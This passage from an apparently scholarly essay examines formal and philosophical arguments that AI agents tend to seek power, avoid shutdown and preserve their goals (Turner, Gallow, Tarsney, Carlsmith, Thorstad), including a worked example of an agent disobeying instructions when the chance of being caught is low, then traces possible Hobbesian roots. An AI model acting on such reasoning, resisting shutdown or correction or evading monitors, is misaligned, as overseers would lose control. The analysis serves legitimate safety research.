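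In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points to another gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious account is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires specifying how likely the goal would otherwise have been.

### The formal version

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made "many goals" precise using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a way of training software with rewards. Its setting is a Markov decision process, which resembles a one-player board game. The process has a finite number of states, like the squares on a board, and a set of actions. Its rules give the probability of reaching each state after each action, which depends on the player's current state but not on how the player got there.

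A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the player collects that number on each turn spent there. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward next turn counts relative to the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the largest possible discounted total reward.

Turner and colleagues keep the board the same and vary the reward function, which stands for the agent's final goal. They can then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They define the power of a state as the average, across reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

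Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward an agent could collect from s onwards. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and the agent comes to care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

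#### An example with three outcomes

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left road leads to outcome A, where the agent must stay forever. The right road leads to a junction, where the agent can choose outcome B or outcome C and then stay in that outcome. The agent cares only about its long-run reward, so the journey makes no difference.

The agent knows how much it likes each outcome, but an observer does not. The observer treats the three rewards as independent random numbers from the same distribution, with no chance of a tie. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, whatever that distribution is. The right-hand road is better if B or C is the best outcome, so the probability that the agent should turn right is 2/3.

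To calculate power, the observer has to choose a distribution. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. On the left the agent gets the reward for A, which averages 1/2. On the right it gets the larger of the rewards for B and C. The larger reward is below some number x only if both are, which has probability x², and a little calculus then gives an average of 2/3. At the junction, V(s) − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) times the larger reward, so the fraction in the definition of power cancels, and the junction's power is 2/3.

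The two figures of 2/3 measure different things. Doubling every reward would raise the average best reward on the right to 4/3, but the probability that right is best would still be 2/3. Adding outcomes on the right would increase both. With nine outcomes there and one on the left, the probability is 9/10, and so is the average best reward on the original scale.

#### Why symmetry matters

Turner and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming that rewards are random. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C. A gets the 3 in two of these, so left is best in those two and right is best in the other four.

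A general result can be proved by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left the best choice, exchanging the rewards for A and B makes right the best choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so those that favour left cannot be in the majority. The swap works because the right-hand road contains a copy of everything on the left, and something more.

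This matters for shutdown because programmers often represent it as a state the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues use the example of the video game Pac-Man, where moving left can kill the player but staying alive lets the player reach thousands of other positions. Most ways of assigning rewards to those positions, including many unlike the game's usual score, make it better not to die immediately.

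The swapping argument guarantees only "at least half". Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They prove that in a small example with one shutdown state and three other places to stay, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the arrangements. They suggest that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

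#### When more power is a detour

The action that leads to more power is not always the one that suits most goals. Suppose one road leads directly to a junction, from which the agent can reach outcomes B and C, and another leads there through a station, where the agent can also stay forever (outcome D). The station has more power than the junction because it gives access to three outcomes instead of two. With rewards between 0 and 1, its power approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, compared with 2/3 for the junction.

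But if agents mind delay at all, only the one-third who like D best should go to the station, and the rest do better to take the direct road. Turner and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that acting optimally does not always mean seeking power, so their main result is not true by definition.

#### What the theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their theorems cover agents that choose perfectly in a finite world and can always see what state they are in. Their count also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good reward functions and are more likely to end up with some than others.

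Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption that agents choose perfectly. They considered a range of ways to make decisions, including random choice and learning from experience, and found that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. A swapping argument can apply to such an agent even if it isn't optimal.

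In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the earlier result. Turner wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Turner argued that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Rewards change a system during training, but the trained system need not have reward as its goal. A theorem that holds for most reward functions therefore may not hold for most goals that training would produce. Applying it to a real system first requires finding out what that system is trying to achieve.

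### Gallow's weaker biases

Gallow concedes a lot to Bostrom by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, who has random desires and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Gallow then asks whether an observer who knows only this can predict that she will seek survival, resources or power.

Gallow answers in part by distinguishing having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. One might reply that pursuing such things would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence like Sia. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia would face few of them is making an assumption about her desires.

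Gallow then proves that in a single decision between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The fork is a different case, because there the agent makes a second choice, between B and C, at the junction. If a coin toss decided between them instead, the right-hand road would be worth the average of the two rewards rather than the larger one, and it would beat A only half the time. Having two possible outcomes on the right is an advantage only if the agent can choose between them.

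With more than two actions, or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** The expected utility of an action that could lead to ten different worlds is an average of ten random numbers, so it is usually close to the middle. The utility of an action with one certain result is a single random number, which is more often very high or very low. The best of several actions is therefore more likely to be a predictable one.
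- **Keeping one's desires.** Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. She may also care about the change itself. She is then comparing one outcome with the better of two, so Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If her liking for each of the three outcomes is an independent random number from the same distribution, as in the fork example, the probability is 2/3.
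- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes in all and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait on the first day with probability 4/5.

None of these is quite a bias towards power. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she would decide afterwards. Trying to wipe out humanity might also leave more to chance, because the result would depend on how people fought back. Gallow adds that humans may give Sia more decisions to make, so a world without them could offer her fewer choices.

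Gallow's most surprising case is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so the bias towards more choices makes her likely to risk her life. Outside such a game, staying alive usually gives an agent more choices. The case is a good objection to treating survival and having more choices as identical, but it is weak evidence that real machines would be careless about survival.

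Southan, Ward and Semler also question goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's result, which is about what Sia is likely to do when she compares possible futures by her present desires.

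### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney agrees with Gallow that the thesis needs to be stated more carefully, but thinks it contains an important truth. In his model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

Like Gallow, Tarsney gives the agent random goals. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He does not assume that its attitudes to different outcomes are independent.

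If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If a position improves the agent's chances whatever its goals are, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Having plenty of money might do this, since it can raise the chance of almost any outcome. Survival also fits the model, because a living agent can still do nothing, which is all a dead one can do, and it usually has other options too.

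Gallow had objected that such claims can be trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's goals without sacrificing anything, then it is useful by definition, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the result also shows what agents will give up for power, since an agent that is better off with more power will accept a small enough risk to get it.

#### Why options cannot always be ranked

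Tarsney sees a greater difficulty in the fact that real choices usually involve trade-offs. He proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power could predict what random agents tend to choose. His proof works for any set of three or more outcomes, so the three from the fork are enough.

Suppose an agent can have one of two machines. The veto machine lets it rule out one of three outcomes and gives the other two equal chances. The boost machine lets it pick one outcome, then gives that outcome a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. The table shows the best chance of a satisfactory result for two kinds of agent.

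| Agent | Veto machine | Boost machine |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with anything except one outcome | 1 | 4/5 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the veto, and one that is hard to please should choose the boost. No ranking of the two machines by power would predict both choices. An observer who knows nothing about the agent can't say which machine it will take, because the best guess depends on which kind of agent is more common.

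Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. An agent with it could do at least as well as with either machine. Tarsney thinks that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, so the thesis is more useful for predicting what a machine will do if it has a good chance of controlling the world. It is less useful if even the strongest machine would be one of many competitors and would have to give up other things it wanted, as a politician gives up a quiet private life.

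An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney accepts that this possibility prevents anyone from being certain what the agent will do. But he suggests that an observer who knows nothing about its goals should think it equally likely to like or dislike power, so it could still be more likely to seek power overall. This reply works only for an observer with no such knowledge. A company that has trained a system to avoid seeking power has some reason to expect a dislike of it, though not a guarantee.

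### Carlsmith on incentives

Carlsmith claims that AI systems with problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power, but only "other things equal", and the alternatives rarely have equal downsides or risks. His argument does not require every AI system to seek power.

The incentive to turn right at the fork can be too weak if the agent risks being caught. Suppose an agent values A at 0.5 and B at 0.8, but has to break its instructions to reach the junction. If its operators catch it, they shut it down and it gets 0. If p is the probability that they catch it, turning right is worth 0.8 × (1 − p), which is more than the 0.5 it would get from A only when p is below 37.5 per cent.

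If the operators make A worth 0.75 to the agent, it will take the right-hand road only if p is below about 6 per cent. A better monitor or a dislike of breaking instructions would also discourage the agent from taking that road. Power is useful to this agent in every version of the example, but seeking it is rational only if the likely gain outweighs the risk and whatever the agent must give up.

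The claim about power is also only one part of Carlsmith's case. Thorstad sets out six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful, agentic AI systems at a reasonable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
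5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

The second premise concerns the incentives of the people who build AI, not those of the AI itself, as in the example above, and the two can have opposite effects. A company might profit from a system that acts independently for long periods, but if the company also pays for good monitoring, the system may have little to gain from disobeying.

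### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks that Carlsmith's conclusion needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. Many agents must be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Seeking some power is not enough, since anyone who works for a salary does that. Thorstad calls the stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that nobody has adequately supported it.

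#### Misaligned goals

Carlsmith and others support the claim by arguing that AI systems will have goals that people didn't intend. Thorstad replies that the danger depends on how far those goals are from the intended ones. A machine that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. A dangerous machine would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it would disempower people to achieve it.

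Researchers have found many smaller mistakes. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that the systems were very simple. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

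This is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task, where the harm might come from a series of small steps and nobody asks about the whole plan. The tomato example shows that a machine can exploit a badly chosen reward, but not that it would seek power over people. Neither side can settle the matter with such cases. Tarsney points out that people worried about catastrophe don't need near-certainty, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry anyone.

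#### The theorems

Thorstad's objection to the formal argument is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to rule. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions favour keeping options open, and they conjecture that agents would therefore gather resources at other agents' expense. But an agent whose goal is to save the whales also does better with more options. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and whether using it would harm people depends on the goals.

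Thorstad also asks what would happen if programmers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent could move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland were large enough, it would contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem most reward functions would favour entering it.

The same trick works at the fork. If we divide outcome A into a hundred versions that differ only in the number of sheep, and let the agent choose among them, left is best with probability 100/102, assuming all 102 rewards are independent. One could object, surely rightly for most goals, that an agent would value all hundred versions almost equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

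A defender of the theorems can answer that most goals people give machines concern the world outside the machine. An agent that wants to build houses can't build any while it is switched off or counting sheep, which is a good reason to expect it to avoid both. But this reason depends on what the agent wants, so a defender who relies on it is no longer predicting behaviour without knowing anything about goals.

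Thorstad's last objection is that swapping an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent was to have the swapped values. Suppose a man is happy to help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. If someone swapped the values he places on these actions, he would be a robber, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have become one, because his values came from his upbringing. In the same way, most rearrangements of a machine's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown even if its training made those rearrangements very unlikely.

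Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether it is hard in practice depends on how people train AI systems, so counting rearrangements does not settle the question.

### Which versions need rivals

The theorems of Turner and colleagues are a general-means argument without a security argument, because they have only one agent. Other people could appear in the model as part of the board, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, but they would have no goals of their own. An agent that likes B best goes from the fork to B and stays there. It never needs a fourth or fifth outcome to protect B.

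Tarsney's results and the biases Gallow describes also concern a single agent. Omohundro's argument depends only partly on other agents. His chess robot could use more energy even if it were alone on a planet, but it resists being switched off because somebody else might do it. In his talk, Omohundro also gives competitors as a reason for agents to become rational. He mentions that an agent in a conflict may have a reason to change its own goals, by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting its opponents know. Bostrom's pi machine likewise has reason to eliminate threats only if something could threaten it.

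The argument for catastrophe does need other agents, because the predicted catastrophe is that machines disempower people. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek power tend to take it from others. They cite experiments with two-player games in which an agent behaved like an enemy when it tried to reduce a human's influence on the game, and helpfully when it tried to increase that influence. But the designers gave the agents those aims, so the experiments don't show that an agent with some other goal would choose to reduce anybody's influence.

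Tarsney explains why one agent's power need not reduce another's. If some friends are ordering a pizza and would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power in that situation must also try, at least to some extent, to take it from the others.

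## Who cites Hobbes, and through whom his argument travelled

If the AI argument came from *Leviathan*, we might expect to find Hobbes cited in the papers that introduced it. Bostrom doesn't mention him in the main text, 22 notes or reference list of his 2012 paper on instrumental convergence.

The absence of Hobbes from Bostrom's paper means more than it would in a purely technical paper, because Bostrom acknowledges older philosophy. He compares the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and he cites three modern defences of that view. Hume had read Hobbes and names him in the *Treatise of Human Nature*, so one could try to connect Bostrom's paper to Hobbes through Hume. But Hume's view helps to explain why a clever machine might have any goal whatsoever, not why machines with different goals would want the same means. Bostrom adds that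 the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

Bostrom could naturally have cited *Leviathan* in two other passages. In one, he observes that people gather far more resources than they need to live, largely to gain status, friends and influence. Hobbes counts friends and reputation as forms of power. In the other, Bostrom argues that a machine whose goals concern only its home planet would still have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, partly to build ever stronger defences around the planet. This is close to the security argument, but the notes to the passage are about discount rates, paperclips and how fast space probes could spread.

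The paper mentions Hannah Arendt, who had quoted the "power after power" sentence in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, but only in the claim that her brain was nearly identical to the comedian Benny Hill's.

### The sources that AI writers do name

Omohundro's argument came from economics. In the 2008 talk transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro asks how a robot that plays both chess and checkers should choose between them. The answer is to give each outcome a utility, an idea Omohundro credits to the mathematician John von Neumann, with later extensions by the economist Robert Aumann.

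Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published the main result in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Suppose the robot values a win at chess at 1 and no win at all at 0. If it is indifferent between a certain win at checkers and a 60 per cent chance of a win at chess, then a win at checkers is worth 0.6 to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one set of numbers like these, called utilities, accounts for all of those choices, and the agent behaves as if it were maximising its average utility.

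The theorem is not about power and would apply equally well to an agent that wanted to own nothing. Omohundro got from the theorem to the drives by adding that almost any goal requires physical resources. Someone who knew some economics and physics could take both steps without having heard of Hobbes.

The idea of a machine that gathers resources for a harmless purpose also predates Omohundro's talk. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard AI textbook, credit Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, with suggesting that a machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. The general-means argument in Minsky's example doesn't depend on rivals or on a fear of losing what one has.

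Later writers also drew on technical sources. Turner and colleagues used the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and Gallow used decision theory. Carlsmith, in a sentence that Tarsney quotes, says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition." None of these arguments has Hobbes's account of human beings as a premise. A passing reference to Hobbes elsewhere in their works would show that these writers knew of him, but not that they drew their arguments from his.

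Neither Tarsney nor Thorstad mentions Hobbes in the text or references, even though both papers look closely at what "power" means. Tarsney notes that the ordinary word can mean the ability to bring about what one wants, or the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, wanted or not. Hobbes's definition would have been a convenient example of the first meaning. Both philosophers trace instrumental convergence to Omohundro and Bostrom and no further back.

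Two philosophers who examined the argument in detail, in papers from 2025 and 2026, saw no need to bring in Hobbes as either its source or an earlier example. Their papers cannot show what Omohundro had read by 2008. He or Bostrom may have remembered Hobbes from school without citing him, but the same could be said of almost any author and any famous book, so this possibility is not evidence that the argument descends from Hobbes.

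### AI writing that does cite Hobbes

Other writing about AI often mentions Hobbes, mostly for reasons unrelated to the pursuit of power. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland credited Hobbes with "prophetically launching Artificial Intelligence" because Hobbes had described reasoning as a kind of calculation. Russell and Norvig mention Hobbes for the same reason in their history of the field.

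Bostrom cites their textbook, which makes it a documented route by which Hobbes's name could have reached the AI risk literature. But the textbook presents Hobbes's view that people add and subtract in their heads, which doesn't explain why they seek power. Bostrom cites it on a different subject, the value of information to someone making a decision.

Other writers use Hobbes's state of nature or his sovereign. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues put agents run by a language model into a simulated struggle for survival. The agents fought at first, but later accepted an absolute ruler and lived in peace. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Hobbes, so the agents may have been repeating his story rather than confirming it. The researchers also gave the agents human-like drives, whereas the AI risk argument is about what agents would do without them.

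Writers on politics and AI governance have also used the figure of Leviathan. David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) starts from Hobbes's description of the state as an artificial man, and treats states and companies as artificial agents that people built long before computers. In the essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond asks whether governments will be able to keep order as AI spreads. Both writers are interested in the state Hobbes thought people should build, and their arguments don't depend on his explanation of why individuals want more and more power.

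#### An experiment with Hobbesian agents

Unlike the other works, *Escaping the State of Nature* quotes Hobbes's sentence about "power after power" and applies his psychology to machines. William Long wrote it in 2019 as an undergraduate thesis in computer science and government at Harvard. He argues that a simple learning program fits Hobbes's picture of human beings rather well, because it is a physical mechanism that acts on past experience, has no standard of good beyond what its rewards make attractive, and has no natural ties to other programs.

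Long takes the desire for power from Hobbes's theory of appetite, using the general-means argument that if desires cause all action, the ability to satisfy them becomes central. Long does not quote the "cannot assure" sentence that follows "power after power" in *Leviathan*, and takes insecurity from chapter 13 instead.

Long designed the Civilization Game to test Hobbes's remedy. Four agents start in the corners of a sixteen-square board and take turns moving. An agent takes ownership of each square it occupies. On its turn, it gets one point for each square it owns and ten more if it enters another agent's territory, but it loses 25 if another agent has invaded its territory since its last turn. Each invasion therefore gives the invader ten points but lowers the group's total by 15.

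The agents used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how good each action has turned out to be in each situation. Ordinary Q-learners improved slowly over 250,000 steps and only occasionally had a positive total score. Long then changed the agents and the game in three ways:

- **Shared learning.** Whenever one agent moved, the others also updated their tables, as though they had made the same move in its place.
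- **Voting.** Agents could vote to defer to a sovereign. If more than half did so, all four had to stay where they were and farm until the next vote.
- **Rewards and penalties.** After a successful vote, every agent got a bonus. After a failed one, those who had voted to defer lost 10 points.

These agents soon learned to defer, and invasions fell to zero.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rules of the vote produced much of the peace directly. Agents that have to stay where they are cannot invade anyone. The bonus was also large, so the agents may simply have learned to collect it. Long gives it as 10 points in one place and 15 in another. Even at 10, the group gets 40 points after each successful vote, while farming the whole board would bring in at most 16 points a round.

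The comparison was also uneven because ordinary Q-learners could not learn that deferring brought a bonus. They received the same bonus if most of them happened to defer, but Long did not let them update their tables with it. Long tested all three changes together, so nobody can tell which of them produced the result. Long suggests testing them separately in future.

Long also matched agents that had learned to cooperate against agents that had not, to see what kind of dilemma the game was. In about two-thirds of 15 runs it was a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, but not cooperating is safer if the other player might not. Ruth faced the same choice when she was a moderate and could not be sure of Tom. But the differences were small. In the run that Long reports in full, two cooperative agents averaged 0.459 points a step and two uncooperative ones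 averaged 0.455.

The game leaves out the reason Hobbes's moderate man seeks more power. Owning more squares earns an agent more points, but it doesn't make the agent harder to invade, and it gives the others more places to attack. An agent that would be content with four squares has no reason to take a fifth for safety. So Long took the sentence from Hobbes but did not build its reasoning into the experiment.

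Long's thesis clearly draws on Hobbes and cites him, but it is not connected to the literature on AI risk. Its extensive bibliography includes Macpherson, Gauthier and Hampton, but not Omohundro or Bostrom. It describes its application of Hobbes to AI as the first of its kind. If Omohundro had taken the AI drives from *Leviathan* eleven years earlier and said so, Long would have had a predecessor to cite.

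### German intermediaries

Horkheimer's case is different because he certainly knew Hobbes's work and discussed its theory of natural law in 1930. An intermediary matters here only if Horkheimer got the argument about power from it.

Horkheimer drew on Wilhelm Dilthey and Bernhard Groethuysen, whom he cites in a 1936 footnote. Dilthey (1833–1911) was a historian of ideas who had studied how sixteenth- and seventeenth-century thinkers explained human nature, and Groethuysen was his student. Dilthey grouped Hobbes and Spinoza with other philosophers who started from self-preservation. Horkheimer presents them the same way, so the link is well documented for that doctrine. It is not evidence that either historian passed on the argument of chapter 11, since Horkheimer doesn't make that argument in the passage where he cites them.

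The sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies (1855–1936) did much to revive the study of Hobbes in Germany. In 1889 he published editions of *The Elements of Law* and *Behemoth*, and he later wrote a book on Hobbes's life and ideas. His best-known work, *Community and Society* (1887), contrasts the close ties of a family or village with a commercial society in which everyone is on his own and on guard against everyone else. Tönnies acknowledged that he owed much of his picture of commercial society to Hobbes.

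The link from Hobbes to Tönnies is therefore documented, and the next link, from Tönnies to Horkheimer, is plausible. Horkheimer was writing about Hobbes in a country where Tönnies was the leading authority on Hobbes, and the institute's journal published an article by Tönnies in 1935. If Horkheimer did learn from Tönnies, he most likely took from him the idea that Hobbes had described commercial society. That is a claim about which people Hobbes's theory fits, and Horkheimer could accept it without taking any interest in why power has to grow.

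#### Marx and the capitalist who cannot stop

Karl Marx is the most promising candidate for passing on Hobbes's argument. He had read at least part of *Leviathan* carefully. In *Capital* (1867), he quotes Hobbes's remark that a man's worth is the price of using his power. Marx thought Hobbes had come close to his own idea that workers sell their power to work, not the work itself. The remark is in chapter 10, one chapter before "power after power."

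Later in the same book, Marx comes very close to Hobbes's security argument. He says that competition forces each capitalist to "keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it." Like Hobbes's moderate man, a mill owner might be satisfied with what he has. But if his rivals spend their profits on better machines, they can sell cloth for less than it costs him to make, so he must buy better machines too or lose his mill.

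Marx does not mention Hobbes in this passage. He supports the claim that love of power is part of the desire for riches by quoting Martin Luther on moneylenders. He also had his own good explanation for why the mill owner cannot stop, since he was writing about industries where people could watch it happen. Hobbes could plausibly have suggested the idea to him, but this is undocumented.

The link from Marx to Horkheimer is easy to establish, because Horkheimer led an institute of Marxists. The gangs and monopolies he described in 1941, which have to grow because staying small has become too expensive, resemble Marx's capitalist more than Hobbes's kings. So Horkheimer could have got a version of the security argument from Marx without noticing it in *Leviathan*. His version would descend indirectly from Hobbes if Marx had got the argument there, but it would be an independent parallel if Marx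 had worked it out from the cotton trade.

Marx also used Hobbes's phrase "war of all against all". In a letter of 1862, he joked that Darwin had found English society among the animals, with its competition and struggle for existence, and that this was Hobbes's war. Hobbes used the phrase to describe life without a government. Marx applied it to a country with a government and a thriving market, as Horkheimer did in 1936 when he called free competition a permanent state of war. This part of the argument's history is easier to trace, but Marx and Horkheimer took up Hobbes's description of the war, in a new setting, and not his explanation of why people in it need more power.

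#### Borkenau's book for the institute

Franz Borkenau's *The Transition from the Feudal to the Bourgeois World-Picture* (1934) appeared in the institute's series with a foreword by Horkheimer. Borkenau discussed Hobbes at length and tried to explain the mechanical view of nature by how people organised work in early factories. Horkheimer therefore had access to a Marxist account of Hobbes two years before he published *Egoism and the Freedom Movement*.

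The institute had reservations about Borkenau's book. In 1935 its journal published a long criticism by the economist Henryk Grossmann, who argued that machines, not the division of labour among craftsmen, had inspired the mechanical view of nature. There is documentary evidence that Horkheimer knew the book, and it plausibly influenced his habit of explaining Hobbes's ideas by the society Hobbes lived in. But Horkheimer's essay follows Borkenau much more in method than in anything about power, and both men could have learned the method from Marx independently.

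### British and American intermediaries

#### James Mill

In his *Essay on Government* (1820), the Scottish philosopher James Mill derived an endless desire for power in a way that looks like Hobbes's. His argument has four steps:

1. People want pleasure and want to avoid pain.
2. Other people's actions are the most useful means to both.
3. Power is the assurance that other people will act as one wishes.
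4. There is always another person whose obedience would be useful, and always some further way in which he could obey, so the desire for power has no limit.

Mill concluded that no ruler would voluntarily stop at a moderate amount of power, so the people needed representatives to keep their government in check. Hobbes had drawn the opposite conclusion and defended absolute rule.

This is a general-means argument in which the means is other people. It has no security argument, because Mill's ruler wants more subjects for what they can do for him, not because he fears his neighbours. It is therefore closer to what Hobbes says about dominion in *De Cive* than to chapter 11 of *Leviathan*. The fourth step is also stronger than the others justify. A landowner may have a use for an eleventh servant, but he also has to feed and watch him, and at some point another servant will be more trouble to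 keep than his work is worth.

Mill knew Hobbes's work and later defended him against the historian James Mackintosh. His circle also admired Hobbes, and one of its younger members, William Molesworth, edited the standard nineteenth-century collection of Hobbes's writings. Mill could plausibly have got the argument from Hobbes, but as a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who explained all conduct by pleasure and pain, he could also have reached it by asking what gives people pleasure. Even if Mill did get it from Hobbes, this does not connect Hobbes to the AI arguments, since Bostrom does not cite Mill, and Omohundro's economics came from a theory of consistent choice that does not deal with ruling over people.

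#### Talcott Parsons

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons passed on the general-means argument more clearly than anyone else. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), he set out what he called the Hobbesian problem of order. People have all sorts of ends, which do not form a system. Whatever those ends are, other people's services help achieve them, and force and fraud are often the quickest ways to get those services. Everyone will therefore seek power over everyone else unless something prevents it.

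Parsons quotes Hobbes's definition of power and names Hobbes as the source of the reasoning he is explaining, so the link is documented. He thought Hobbes had shown what would go wrong if people shared no values, and concluded that real societies hold together because their members share some.

Parsons also called ends of this kind "random," meaning that people's ends have no orderly relation to one another. Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney also ask what an agent would do if its goals were random, but they use probability distributions to represent an observer who does not know what the agent wants. Bostrom, Tarsney and Thorstad do not include Parsons in their reference lists. The evidence so far firmly supports a route from Hobbes to Parsons, but it shows only a resemblance between Parsons's argument and the AI arguments.

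#### Rational-choice theory

"Rational choice" refers both to the mathematics of consistent preferences, which Omohundro used, and to a way of explaining politics by people's self-interested decisions. Only the political version has close ties to Hobbes. Von Neumann's first paper on game theory, from 1928, was about parlour games. Philosophers such as Gauthier, Kavka and Hampton later used game theory to interpret Hobbes, but their work doesn't show that he influenced the mathematics.

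Political scientists did take from Hobbes the question of how self-interested people can cooperate when nobody forces them to. Robert Axelrod raises it at the start of *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and mentions Hobbes's answer. The book describes tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and researchers who study groups of AI agents have cited it ever since. *Escaping the State of Nature* belongs to this tradition. Besides the philosophers, it draws on Mancur Olson, an economist who argued that large groups often fail to pursue even an interest they all share, and on Brian Skyrms, who modelled the social contract as a stag hunt.

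This is the best-documented route from Hobbes to any part of AI research, and it passed on the problem of cooperation. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has two choices and a fixed set of scores, and he cannot use one round's winnings to protect himself in the next. A researcher can therefore study such games without encountering the claim that people need ever more power.

#### John Rawls

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it or their own aims in life. He thought they would still want certain "primary goods," which are useful whatever one's plans are. His list includes liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He assumed that people would prefer more of these goods to less.

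Rawls makes a general-means argument that is in one way closer to the AI version than Hobbes's is. Rawls's people do not know their own aims, and Bostrom's observer does not know the machine's, so each has to work out, without that knowledge, what would be worth having. Hobbes's people usually know what they want today, and are unsure only of what they will want later and whether they will still be able to get it.

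Rawls knew *Leviathan* well and lectured on it at Harvard. But in *A Theory of Justice* he names Locke, Rousseau and Kant as his main predecessors in the social contract tradition, and sets Hobbes aside in a note because, he says, *Leviathan* raises special problems. The evidence therefore supports only a likeness between Rawls's primary goods and Hobbes's idea, not a finding that Rawls took them from Hobbes. A link from Rawls to Bostrom is plausible, because philosophers of Bostrom's generation could hardly avoid Rawls, but Rawls too is missing from Bostrom's references.

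#### Realists in international relations

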